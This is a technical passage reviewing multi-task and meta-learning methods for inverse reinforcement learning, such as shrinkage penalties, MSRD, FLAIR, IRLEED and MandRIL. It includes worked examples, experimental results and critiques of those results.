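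$$\theta_i = w\,\theta_i^{\text{own}} + (1-w)\,\bar\theta, \qquad w = \frac{0.25\,n}{0.25\,n + \lambda},$$

where $\theta_i^{\text{own}}$ is the estimate from the task's own data alone. Statisticians call this shrinkage towards the mean. With $\lambda = 0.5$, two demonstrations give the task's own data half the weight, and fifty give them 96%. If a driver's own trips suggest a weight of 3 and the mean is 1, the estimate is 2 after two demonstrations and 2.92 after fifty.

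Shrinkage also corrects the infinite estimates that small samples can produce. Let the mean across tasks be 2 and $\lambda$ be 0.5. If the demonstrator with true log-odds of 2.20 turns left on all five visits to a junction, the penalised estimate is 2.66. If the demonstrator turns right on one of the five visits, the estimate is 1.63 with the penalty and 1.39 without it.

This calculation sums the log-likelihood over demonstrations, as the paper's printed loss does. The paper's gradient instead uses *average* feature counts, which would keep the weight on a task's own data at 33% in this example regardless of the number of demonstrations. An analyst who uses averages therefore has to reduce $\lambda$ for that weight to rise as the data grow.

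If a task's demonstrations contain no information about some part of the reward, the curvature there is zero and the estimate equals the mean. This can fill gaps sensibly. For example, a careful driver's trips may never go near a dangerous road, but the other drivers' rewards can give that road a low value. Among rewards that differ only by a shaping term, the penalty selects the one closest to the mean, but the demonstrations cannot show whether it is the right one.

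### Gold, silver and lava

Gleave and Habryka tested the method on a 9-by-9 gridworld with walls, two types of ordinary ground, lava, gold and silver. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to either side with probability 0.1 each. The three tasks use the same map and differ only in the value of gold and silver:

| Task | Ordinary ground | Lava | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
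| A | −1 or 0, by type | −10 | 0 | 1 |
| B | −1 or 0, by type | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| A+B | −1 or 0, by type | −10 | 1 | 1 |

The simulated demonstrators followed the maximum entropy model exactly. Each of the three tasks served in turn as the target. The algorithm received between 0 and 100 demonstrations of the target task and 1,000 of each of the other two. Gleave and Habryka gave the algorithm the dynamics but not which squares held which objects, so it had to learn a separate reward for every square. They ran each test with five random seeds.

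After two target demonstrations, the penalised method produced a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and one demonstration was enough in the best run. Separate fitting needed at least 50 demonstrations even in its best run, and several runs still earned negative total reward after 100.

Merging all the demonstrations worked only for A+B, because a policy that collects either metal is close to optimal for someone who likes both. Merging never earned a positive value on A or B. This was a hard test, since the target supplied less than 5% of the merged data. But merging also did badly when Tran and colleagues gave each task the same number of decisions, from 100 to 10,000, in simulations of navigation, driving and content recommendation.

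With no target demonstrations, every method failed on A and B. The mean could not help because, as the table shows, when A is the target, the other tasks' rewards are 1 and 1 for gold and 0 and 1 for silver, which average to 1 for gold and 0.5 for silver. A policy based on that average would prefer gold, which is worth nothing in task A. However, the algorithm could learn where the lava was from the other tasks' data. This is probably why one or two demonstrations were enough, since they mainly had to show which metal the demonstrator wanted.

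Gleave and Habryka also compared penalty strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which correspond to priors with standard deviations of 10, 3.2 and 1. The middle value gave the highest average result and the least variation between runs. With $\lambda = 0.01$, results varied widely when the target had few demonstrations, as expected from a weak prior. They also varied widely with $\lambda = 1$, although a standard deviation of 1 isn't obviously too narrow, since the true rewards differ by at most 1 on any square. Gleave and Habryka conjecture that a strong penalty makes the result very sensitive to which demonstrations happen to be available for the other tasks.

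All three strengths gave near-optimal results after 20 target demonstrations, so a poor choice of $\lambda$ worsens the results but does not make the method fail. The main comparison used $\lambda = 0.1$, the best value in the same gridworld, which slightly favours the penalised method. An analyst with only two target demonstrations can't check $\lambda$ against the target's true reward. They could instead withhold most of the data for a well-recorded task and see which $\lambda$ best recovers that task's reward.

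### Where the saving comes from

The penalised method needed fewer target demonstrations but more demonstrations in total. The successful runs used 2,001 or 2,002, whereas learning all three rewards separately, at 50 each, would take 150. The method therefore makes sense when the other tasks' data already exist, or when many new tasks will follow. If each new task saved 48 demonstrations, it would take 42 tasks to make up for collecting the first 2,000 specially.

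The set-up was also favourable in other ways. The demonstrations were labelled by task, so the algorithm did not have to sort them itself, as grouping methods do. The rewards differed in only two types of object. The algorithm also learned a reward for each square, so what it carried over was partly a map of the lava, which would not help in a gridworld with a different layout.

Like maximum entropy IRL, the method needs known dynamics. AIRL does not, but its reward is a neural network, and averaging network weights is less meaningful. Gleave and Habryka point out that the reward may change a lot with a small change in some weights and hardly at all with a large change in others. For networks, they used meta-learning instead.

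Information in the gridworld flowed almost entirely one way, from two tasks with plenty of data to one with very little. Many mixed datasets have little data for every task, with perhaps five trips from each of a hundred drivers. Theory suggests that shrinkage helps there too. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2022) shows that this kind of penalty gives the classic James–Stein estimator when its strength is chosen from the data in a particular way. For four or more tasks, each with one unknown number and normally distributed noise of equal variance, this estimator has a lower expected total squared error than separate estimates, whatever the true numbers are. If 100 tasks share the same true number and each separate estimate has a noise variance of 1, the expected total squared error falls from 100 to 3.

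*Asymptotic Behavior of Multi–Task Learning* (Alrashdi, Dhifallah and Sifaou, 2026) analyses the same penalty for models that predict labels from many input variables. In the limit of large datasets and many variables, fitting the tasks jointly is equivalent to fitting each one separately with extra regularisation terms that depend on how similar the tasks are. In the paper's simulations, prediction error falls as the number of tasks grows. Neither analysis covers IRL, where some parts of a reward can have much more data than others.

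### Unusual tasks

The James–Stein guarantee covers the total error across tasks, not the error on each one. Suppose ten drivers each give two demonstrations and $\lambda$ is again 0.5. Separate estimates give nine drivers a weight of −2 on toll roads and the tenth, who likes them, a weight of 1. The mean is −1.7. Shrinkage moves the nine only to −1.85, but it moves the tenth to −0.35. At a fork where the branches differ only in the toll, the tenth driver's own data imply a 73% chance of choosing the toll road. The shrunken reward implies 41%, which wrongly suggests that this driver prefers to avoid tolls.

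More data from this driver would correct the mistake, and four demonstrations would be enough to restore the right sign. With two demonstrations, the separate estimate has a noise variance of 2, and shrinkage reduces the expected squared error only for drivers whose true weight is within about 2.4 of the mean. More data from typical drivers would make the mean more precise but no better suited to the tenth driver.

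Duan and Wang propose penalising the distance itself instead of its square. A squared penalty pulls harder the further a task is from the mean, but theirs pulls equally hard at any distance. If its strength is set so that no estimate can move by more than 0.5, the tenth driver's weight falls from 1 to 0.5 and keeps the right sign. The other nine drivers all get the same weight, −1.94. The tenth driver affects this common centre less than it would affect an ordinary mean.

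This remedy relies on the unusual driver's own data to counteract the pull toward the average. If none of the driver's trips offers a choice between a toll road and a free one, either penalty will assign this driver the typical dislike of tolls.

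## One shared goal with individual styles

Gleave and Habryka's penalty keeps the reward *weights* for different tasks close together, which makes little sense for neural networks. Penalising differences between the rewards' *outputs* avoids this problem. It also suits a common kind of mixed data, in which people do the same thing in different ways. Table-tennis players all want to return the ball, for example, but some prefer topspin and others a slice.

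Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) developed this idea into multi-strategy reward distillation (MSRD) in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*. They assume that each demonstrator maximises a shared task reward plus an individual strategy reward. Both rewards are unknown, whereas in repeated IRL the task reward is known.

### Splitting the reward in two

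MSRD writes the reward for strategy $i$ as

$$r_i(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + \alpha_i\,\tilde r_i(s,a),$$

where $r_0$ is the task reward, $\tilde r_i$ is the strategy reward and the analyst sets the weight $\alpha_i$. Both rewards are neural networks. The demonstrations need labels that give their strategy, and each strategy has its own policy $\pi_i$. As in AIRL, a discriminator $D_i = \exp r_i / (\exp r_i + \pi_i)$ tries to tell the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour. Training looks for the rewards that maximise

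$$\sum_i \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations of } i}\big[\log D_i\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[\log(1-D_i)\big] - \alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lvert\tilde r_i\rvert\big] \Big).$$

The first two terms are AIRL's usual objective, and the third penalizes the size of the strategy reward. If 20 strategies all involve keeping a pole upright, storing this preference in each strategy reward would add the penalty 20 times, while storing it once in the task reward $r_0$ adds no penalty. The third term therefore moves whatever the strategies have in common into $r_0$.

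The algorithm cycles through the strategies, running one round of AIRL's training loop for each. In each round, it adjusts $r_0$ and $\tilde r_i$ together to increase the objective, then improves that strategy's policy with $r_i$ as the reward.

Every strategy's demonstrations therefore help train the task reward, but only its own demonstrations train its strategy reward.

### A pendulum, a hopper and a table-tennis robot

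Chen, Paleja and colleagues first tested MSRD on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart balances a pendulum, and the true task reward falls as the pendulum tilts. They trained demonstrators with 20 strategies, such as leaning left, leaning right or rocking the cart back and forth. In the other, a one-legged robot moves forwards by hopping or crawling. These are the correlations between the recovered and true rewards:

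| Reward | Simulation | MSRD | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward (AIRL fitted to all the data) | Pendulum | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| | Hopper | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Strategy reward (AIRL fitted to each strategy) | Pendulum, average of 20 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| | Hopper, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| | Hopper, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The large gain on the pendulum's task reward is consistent with the effect of merging the data, as AIRL mixed the task reward with some of the strategies. The strategy results are harder to interpret. When fitted to one strategy, AIRL estimates the demonstrator's whole reward, but the researchers compared this estimate with the true strategy reward alone. Even a perfect estimate of the whole reward would usually have a correlation below 1 with the strategy reward. The simulated demonstrators also maximised a task reward plus a strategy reward, as MSRD assumes.

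In the real-robot test, ten people guided a robot arm by hand to return balls with a push, a slice or topspin. Each person recorded three forehand and three backhand examples of every stroke. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and it returned 90% successfully with topspin, its best stroke. The true reward was unknown, so the researchers altered recordings of successful returns to make them look like failures. The average task reward fell from 1.48 to 1.28, as it should. But the experimenters chose which strokes people played, so the strategy rewards describe those three strokes rather than the ten people's preferences.

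### Habits that everyone shares

Only the penalty determines how a reward is divided between the task and the strategies. Adding any function to $r_0$ and subtracting it from every $\alpha_i \tilde r_i$ leaves the total rewards unchanged, and therefore the predicted behaviour too, so the demonstrations can't determine the split.

Suppose forehands and backhands are equally good for returning the ball, but four players each enjoy forehands more, by one unit of reward. The correct task reward is the same for both shots, and each strategy reward is one unit higher for forehands. However, MSRD avoids the penalty entirely by putting this preference in the task reward instead. A robot trained on this task reward would favour forehands even though they are no better for returning the ball, and more demonstrations from similar players wouldn't correct this.

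The players don't have to agree for the task reward to favour forehands. Suppose the fourth player instead prefers backhands by one unit, and all four face the choice equally often. With the absolute-value penalty above, the task reward is the median of the players' rewards, so it still favours forehands by one unit. With a squared penalty, it is the mean and favours them by half a unit. Changing $\alpha_i$ does not affect the first result, because $\alpha_i\lvert\tilde r_i\rvert$ always equals $\lvert r_i - r_0\rvert$.

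The split is therefore correct only if the personal preferences balance out, and even then the shaping ambiguity remains. On the pendulum, some of the 20 strategies leaned left and others right, which may help explain the nearly perfect task reward.

A method that replaces the shared reward with shared prohibitions has a similar problem. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) assumes that demonstrators have different preferences but that certain states are forbidden to all of them. The algorithm sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with EM, fits reward weights to each group and then looks for forbidden states among those that nobody visited. It marks a state as forbidden if doing so makes the demonstrations sufficiently more probable.

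Forbidding an unvisited state never worsens the fit, because removing routes that the demonstrators could have taken makes the routes they did take at least as probable. Only the threshold for a "sufficient" improvement stops the algorithm from forbidding every such state. Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 6-by-6 grid with ten demonstrations from an agent that liked grass and ten from one that liked rocks. It correctly marked the water squares as forbidden, but also marked some ordinary squares that neither agent had any reason to visit.

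### Demonstrators who arrive one at a time

MSRD needs all the demonstrations and their labels before training starts. A household robot would instead meet new users over the years, and many of them would resemble earlier ones. Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, adapted MSRD to this setting. Their method, DMSRD, handles each new demonstration as follows:

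1. Try random mixtures of the strategies it already knows. A mixture's action is a weighted average of the actions that the known policies would take.
2. Run each mixture and compare the states it visits with those in the demonstration. If the closest mixture is within a set threshold, accept it.
3. Otherwise, use AIRL to train a new strategy on the demonstration. Keep the new strategy only if it comes closer than the best mixture.
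4. Update the task and strategy rewards.

Averaging actions can produce a very bad action. For example, the average of steering left and steering right around a tree is driving into it. The second step guards against this by running the mixture before accepting it.

The last step adds a term to MSRD's objective. If a demonstration is 25% topspin, it should be a quarter as probable under the topspin reward as a pure topspin demonstration. In the maximum entropy model, this means its total reward should be 1.39 lower. The researchers assume this link between mixture weights and probabilities.

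In *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022) tested essentially the same procedure more widely under the name FLAIR. In experiments with 100 simulated demonstrations, DMSRD needed 5 strategies in one run and 9 in another, while FLAIR needed 17 for the pendulum, 10 for landing a spacecraft and 6 for a two-legged walker.

These numbers probably underestimate what 100 real people would require. The researchers made 95 of the demonstrations by randomly mixing the five policies that produced the other five, so five strategies could in principle account for all 100. DMSRD also received the five original demonstrations first. FLAIR needed an average of 6.3 strategies for the pendulum, 5.3 for the spacecraft and 3.3 for the walker when it received ten demonstrations that were not built as mixtures.

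On the pendulum, finding a mixture took 77% fewer simulated episodes than training a policy to the same quality with AIRL, and 79% fewer than with MSRD. These percentages refer to practice in simulation, not to the number of demonstrations. The comparison excludes three of the ten AIRL policies and four of the MSRD policies because they had not reached that quality after 10,000 episodes, so the true reduction may be larger.

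FLAIR's task reward had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one for the pendulum, but only 0.61 for the spacecraft and 0.58 for the walker. For the spacecraft and walker, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.40 with MSRD, and 0.50 and 0.28 with AIRL. Adding the new term to FLAIR's objective left the pendulum correlation at 0.95 but raised the policies' average return from −129.6 to −38.5.

Twenty-eight people then taught a table-tennis robot their favourite stroke. For each person, FLAIR chose the closest of 20 ready-made mixtures of four strokes that another person had demonstrated. The participants rated how well the robot did the task and matched their style. The chosen mixtures scored 66.9 out of 80 for the task and 96.6 out of 120 for style, compared with 56.6 and 90.0 for policies trained from scratch on each person's demonstrations. This is good evidence for mixing policies, but not for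 splitting rewards, because the researchers trained the four basic strokes by imitation.

Early users can also bias the task reward. With only one strategy, everything about it counts as shared. FLAIR sets a penalty of 0.01 on the strategy reward and 0.0001 on the task reward. If both apply to the squared outputs, 99% of a single demonstrator's reward goes into the task reward. DMSRD therefore splits the rewards only once it has two strategies, and FLAIR only once it has three. Both papers acknowledge that the task reward may still be biased if the first demonstrations are too similar, and the FLAIR paper suggests training on a varied set before deployment.

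### Demonstrators who differ in skill

MSRD assumes that everyone does the shared task nearly as well as possible. In crowdsourced data, some people are much better at it than others, and an analyst may not know which ones are better.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate skill from labels that show only who gave each demonstration. Their method, ILEED, learns a policy and not a reward. With $k$ possible actions, it models demonstrator $i$ as a blend of the best policy $\pi^\star$ and random choice:

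$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^\star(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{k}.$$

The skill $\rho_i(s)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can vary with the state, since one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. The algorithm fits the skills and the best policy together.

In one simulation, three demonstrators each mastered a different one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED's policy scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When all three demonstrators had mastered all three tasks, the policy did slightly worse than they did (0.89 against 0.94). Beliaev and colleagues also applied ILEED to chess endgames played by people in five rating bands. Without seeing the ratings, it ranked the bands in the right order, although its skill estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

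ILEED can confuse low skill with a best policy that is quite random. Suppose there are four actions and every demonstrator chooses the same one 57.5% of the time. They could be experts following a best policy that chooses it 57.5% of the time, or people with a skill of 0.5 when the best policy chooses it 90% of the time. ILEED also treats all mistakes as random, so it cannot represent a novice who always brakes too late.

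Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow for such habits. In their method, IRLEED, demonstrator $i$ acts on a distorted reward with weights $\theta + \epsilon_i$ and has a personal level of consistency $\beta_i$:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big).$$

This is nearly the same split as in MSRD, but the personal part now represents a mistake. The difference matters because a robot that serves a particular person should keep that person's preferences but drop their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

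The split is again not unique, because each person's behaviour depends only on the product $\beta_i(\theta + \epsilon_i)$. With five people and ten features, the data can determine at most 50 numbers, but the model has 65 unknowns. Beliaev and Pedarsani point out that the algorithm could fit the data with a shared reward of zero and a separate reward for each person. For neural networks, they prevent this with a penalty on $\epsilon_i$, as MSRD does with its strategy rewards.

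One test of IRLEED used a gridworld and five simulated demonstrators, who gave 40 demonstrations each. Averaged over 121 combinations of accuracy and consistency, IRLEED's policy did 30.3% better than maximum entropy IRL on the merged data. But the demonstrators' errors were independent and averaged zero, so they tended to cancel out, and the test doesn't show what happens when everyone makes the same mistake. On two Atari games, IRLEED learned from a mixture of computer and human play and scored 17% higher on average than the IRL method it builds on.

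The same person's reliability may also vary between recordings. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers a robot that asks for extra demonstrations after the initial ones. It fits one reward to both sets but gives each feature a separate consistency in each set, because people attend to different things in the two sets.

### Limits on how wrong each demonstrator can be

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid splitting the reward into shared and personal parts. The analyst instead states a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible policy. Let $d_k$ list how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A candidate reward $r$ is acceptable if, for every demonstrator,

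$$\max_d\; r \cdot d - r \cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k,$$

where the maximum is over everything that some policy could achieve. Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of acceptable rewards can only shrink or stay the same. If the limits are correct, it always includes the true reward.

Kim and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied demonstrators can narrow this set down to rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. They also prove that maximum entropy IRL, even with a separate consistency level for each demonstrator, can remain wrong by a fixed amount on data that their own method handles almost perfectly. Maximising the likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, whether or not it is a good choice.

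They illustrated this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. Each of 20 demonstrators knew about a different portal and ignored the rest, so only one demonstrator used any given portal correctly. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under each recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL.

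The results were similar for a small language model that learned to use five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who each knew only one. With all five demonstrators, the recovered reward ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing. The baseline in the gridworld, however, assumed that all demonstrators were equally consistent and had no personal rewards, so that experiment tested the method against merged fitting, not against MSRD or IRLEED.

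The method depends on the stated limits, because limits that are too strict can exclude the true reward and limits that are too loose leave many wrong rewards in the set. When the limits are unknown, the researchers suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results on separate data.

A habit that all the demonstrators share is still a problem, because the set may contain rewards under which the habit is desirable. If the limits are correct, the set also contains the true reward, under which the habit is a mistake. Kim and colleagues choose from this set the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor policy. That reward tends to be high for anything the demonstrators do more often than the poor policy, including their shared habits. Adding a demonstrator who lacks the habit can rule out the rewards under which it is desirable, if that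 person's limit is strict enough.

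## Learning a starting point for new rewards

A reward network with random initial weights has to learn everything about a new task from that task's demonstrations, including facts that hold for every task in the same family, such as that a robot should go round obstacles. Xu and colleagues instead chose the initial weights by meta-learning, which means training on many earlier tasks so that a new one needs little data. Their method, MandRIL ("meta reward and intention learning"), looks for initial weights from which a few training steps on a few demonstrations lead to a good reward. It adapts MAML, a general technique from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), to maximum entropy IRL.

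MSRD assumes that all demonstrators share part of their reward, whereas MandRIL assumes only that there is one starting point from which a few demonstrations are enough to learn the reward for each task. The reward at that starting point can be bad for every task.

### Inner and outer updates

For each training task $i$, the algorithm divides the demonstrations into an adaptation set and a held-out set. Let $\mathcal{L}_i^{A}$ and $\mathcal{L}_i^{H}$ be the log-likelihoods of the two sets under the maximum entropy model. An inner update starts from the shared weights $\theta_0$ and gives the task its own weights:

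$$\theta_i = \theta_0 + \alpha\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_i^{A}(\theta_0).$$

This is ordinary maximum entropy IRL, stopped after one step of size $\alpha$. The outer update then changes the shared weights so that the *adapted* weights make the held-out demonstrations more probable:

$$\theta_0 \leftarrow \theta_0 + \beta \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_0} \mathcal{L}_i^{H}(\theta_i).$$

For a new task, the analyst starts from $\theta_0$ and takes only inner steps. Xu and colleagues trained with one or a few inner steps, but found that results on new tasks kept improving for up to 20 steps.

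A network with two weights shows what the outer update adds. Suppose it computes the reward for a toll road as $u \times w$, where $w$ is how strongly the network responds to toll signs and $u$ is how much that response counts. A free road has a reward of zero. Half the training drivers like toll roads, and half dislike them equally. If $u = 0$, the network predicts that every driver takes the toll road half the time, whatever $w$ is, so $w = 2$ and $w = 0.2$ fit the combined data from all the drivers equally well.

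Suppose we now take one inner step, with $\alpha = 0.5$, on a trip by a driver who chose the toll road. With $w = 2$, the reward for the toll road rises to 1, and the predicted chance that this driver chooses it again rises to 73%. With $w = 0.2$, the reward rises to only 0.01 and the prediction stays at about 50%. The outer update favours $w = 2$ because it makes the driver's held-out trips more probable.

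Computing the outer gradient is the hard part. By the chain rule, it is

$$\nabla_{\theta_0} \mathcal{L}_i^{H}(\theta_i) = \big(I + \alpha\, \nabla^2 \mathcal{L}_i^{A}(\theta_0)\big)\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_i^{H}(\theta_i),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The second derivative describes how the inner step changes when the starting weights change. The inner step compares how often the demonstrators visit each state with how often the current reward predicts that they will, and the prediction comes from solving a planning problem. The outer update therefore has to differentiate through the planning step, following a small change in the starting weights through to the reward, the plan and the predicted visits.

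For deterministic environments, Xu and colleagues derive a rule for the last part of this chain. The rate at which expected visits to one state change with another state's reward equals the covariance between visits to the two states. At a fork with even odds, raising the reward on the left by a small $\delta$ adds $0.25\delta$ to the expected visits on the left and removes $0.25\delta$ from those on the right. Their derivation gives the full covariance matrix, but their printed formula for the outer update keeps only the effect of each state's reward on visits to that same state.

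### The starting point as a prior

Stopping after a few steps keeps a task's weights close to their starting values, much as a prior would. Suppose the log-likelihood of one weight is a parabola that peaks at 3, the starting value is 1, and each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The weight is 1.5 after one step, 2.16 after three and 2.99 after 20. A normal prior centred on 1 would give the same estimates, with more steps corresponding to a wider prior. If the demonstrations contain no information about a weight, its gradient is zero and it stays at its starting value.

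This resembles the penalty Gleave and Habryka used in their gridworld, except that MandRIL chooses the centre by how well the network performs after adaptation rather than by averaging the tasks' weights.

The number of steps plays the role of the penalty strength. MandRIL averages visits over the demonstrations, so using 20 instead of 2 makes the peak at 3 more reliable but does not speed up the approach to it. To give the larger dataset more influence, the analyst has to take more steps.

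The match with a normal prior is exact only for a linear model with a quadratic log-likelihood. For a deep network, Xu and colleagues call it a coarse approximation and say that the adapted weights are unlikely to be the most probable ones under any such prior. MandRIL returns a single reward, so unlike Bayesian IRL, it does not show which other rewards remain plausible.

### SpriteWorld

The first test used SpriteWorld, a family of navigation tasks on a grid of 400 squares with pictures (sprites) of buildings and characters from the game *StarCraft*. In each task, one sprite is the goal and two are obstacles. Entering an obstacle carries a penalty of 8, compared with 2 for grass and 1 for dirt. The reward network receives only an 80-by-80-pixel image of the grid.

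Xu and colleagues trained on 1,000 tasks and tested on 32 new ones. For each new task, they gave the algorithm demonstrations in one layout, then rearranged the objects and measured the value lost in the new layout. A network that had only memorised the demonstrated route would fail this test.

MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations. The only method that matched it was learning from scratch, which needed about 20. Two other meta-learning methods, which gave the demonstrations to a network as an extra input, fitted the original layout well but did badly in the new one. MandRIL still outperformed the other methods when the test used sprites that had not appeared in training.

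It helped that the tasks all had the same penalties for grass, dirt and obstacles, so a new demonstration mainly had to show which sprite was the goal. For the training tasks, the researchers also computed and stored the demonstrator's visit frequencies from the true reward. An analyst with only recordings would have to use noisy estimates of these frequencies.

### Simulated houses

The second test took place in simulated houses. In navigation tasks, the agent had to reach an object or a room, and in fetching tasks it had to pick up an object and carry it elsewhere. The reward network received first-person panoramas with every pixel labelled by object class, so it did not have to learn to recognize objects from their appearance.

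The researchers trained on 1,004 tasks and gave the algorithm five demonstrations of each new one. They tested it on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 tasks in houses it had never seen. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Known houses: navigation | Fetching | All | Unseen houses: navigation | Fetching | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
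| MandRIL | 90.7 | 52.3 | 77.3 | 91.0 | 56.3 | 82.6 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 35.3 | 6.0 | 20.7 | 34.6 | 4.3 | 25.3 |
| IRL from scratch | 87.9 | 42.4 | 65.4 | 89.9 | 48.1 | 76.5 |
| IRL after ordinary pre-training | 83.7 | 37.3 | 60.8 | 89.7 | 38.3 | 73.3 |
| Policy copied from the demonstrations | 8.2 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 3.7 | 9.4 |

MandRIL did best on both kinds of task. Its advantage was eight to ten points on fetching but at most three on navigation, where learning from scratch already succeeded almost 90% of the time. The low scores before adaptation confirm that the starting point was not itself a good reward.

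MandRIL's overall scores are inconsistent with its separate scores for fetching and navigation. The other four rows imply that navigation made up about half the tasks in known houses and two-thirds of those in unseen ones. With those shares, MandRIL's scores would average 72% in known houses and 80% in unseen ones, not the reported 77.3% and 82.6%. Its overall lead over learning from scratch would then be about 6 and 3 points instead of 12 and 6. The separate scores are safer evidence, and they still favour MandRIL.

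### Why ordinary pre-training did harm

Ordinary pre-training follows the average gradient across all the training tasks and then continues training on the new task's demonstrations. It uses the same earlier data as MandRIL, but in both experiments it did worse than starting from random weights, an effect called negative transfer.

Pre-training of this kind fits one reward to conflicting tasks. If some tasks end at a vase and others at a cup, the merged reward is a compromise between them, which the learner must first undo using five demonstrations. In SpriteWorld, pre-training on a single earlier task did about as well as starting from random weights, while pre-training on all of them did worse, so the harm seems to come from averaging the tasks and not from starting with trained weights.

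Xu and colleagues also point out that ordinary pre-training doesn't optimise for performance after adaptation. In the toll-road example, it could just as easily end at $w = 0.2$, where the network hardly responds to a demonstration.

Pre-training also added little in the houses. Even with five demonstrations, learning from scratch uses every view in the house, about 2,258 on average, because planning requires a reward for every state. These views are often varied enough for learning useful visual features without earlier tasks.

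Ordinary pre-training does not always do harm. In *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, Wang, Li and Chan (2021) trained on 3,000 demonstrations each of conservative and neutral lane changes in simulated traffic, then adapted to aggressive ones. Ordinary pre-training reproduced the aggressive drivers' speeds and accelerations better than learning from scratch did, although meta-learning was better still. All three styles aim for a safe lane change, so an average of two is probably a reasonable first guess at the third, whereas an average of "go to the vase" and "go to the cup" is not a good guess at either.

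### The two-flag mountain car

MandRIL has to list every state and know the dynamics. Gleave and Habryka, working independently at about the same time, tried to avoid both requirements by meta-learning the initial weights for AIRL. Differentiating through AIRL would be very expensive, so they used a cheaper method called Reptile:

1. Pick a training task and copy the shared weights $\theta_0$.
2. Run several steps of AIRL on the task's demonstrations to get adapted weights $\theta_i$.
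3. Move the shared weights part of the way towards them: $\theta_0 \leftarrow \theta_0 + \beta(\theta_i - \theta_0)$.

With one step of AIRL per task, this would be the same as following the average gradient. With two or more, the later steps start from partly adapted weights, and the result approximates a form of MAML that ignores second derivatives.

AIRL also trains a policy, which needs a starting point for each task. Gleave and Habryka tried starting from a new random policy each time, which works only if random behaviour reaches most of the important states. They also tried keeping a separate policy for each task, but these policies can become outdated because the shared reward weights keep changing while the algorithm works on other tasks.

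They tested both versions on a variant of mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. Their variant has a flag on the peak at each side, one the goal and the other a decoy. Touching the goal flag gives a reward of 100, touching the decoy gives a penalty of 100, and either one ends the episode. Using the engine also carries a small penalty.

In the easier test, the goal was always on the left in one task and always on the right in the other. AIRL found a near-optimal policy with and without meta-learning, so meta-learning had little room to improve the result. Meta-training had also included the test task, with the goal on the left, so the experiment did not test adaptation to an unfamiliar task.

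In the harder test, the goal was the blue flag in one task and the red flag in the other, and the flags swapped sides at random between episodes. Ordinary AIRL could not reliably solve either task, even with 100 demonstrations. Meta-learning also failed, because Reptile can find a useful starting point only if the AIRL steps make progress on each task.

The demonstrations for each task all served one reward, and the state included the positions of both flags, so mixed data cannot explain the failure. Gleave and Habryka suspect something like mode collapse, a common fault of generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other as AIRL does. In mode collapse, the network that generates examples produces only one kind. Here, the policy might learn to drive left every time, although the demonstrators did so in only half the episodes. The discriminator would then penalise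 driving left, and the policy might switch to driving right every time without ever learning to use the flags' positions.

This is a conjecture, since the researchers did not test remedies for mode collapse. If it is right, it matters for many practical tasks, such as their example of multi-step assembly, where the best course of action depends on how the situation begins.

A second problem arose when they discarded AIRL's policy and trained a new one on the learned reward. Training failed from most random starting points, even when AIRL's own policy performed well. They attribute this to overfitting. During training, the reward only has to separate the demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour, so it can be badly wrong in states that a new policy visits early on. The problem does not always arise. Fu and colleagues successfully trained new policies on AIRL rewards, including the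 one for the ant with two disabled legs. But when it does arise, the analyst has in effect learned only a policy, and loses the main advantage of IRL over imitation.

Gleave and Habryka suggested meta-learning the policy together with the reward, and Wang and colleagues did this for lane changes. Their policy performed well after adapting to about ten demonstrations of the aggressive style. However, they tested only the policy trained alongside the reward, so their results do not show whether that reward could train a new policy.

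### Later gradient-based methods

The early methods had no guarantee that training would converge or that the result would suit a new task. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, provide both guarantees for a method that learns constraints as well as rewards. They prove that the error on a new task is small if the task is close enough to the training tasks. They also avoid computing second derivatives by taking the gradient at two nearby points and dividing the difference by the distance between the points, but this requires solving more planning problems.

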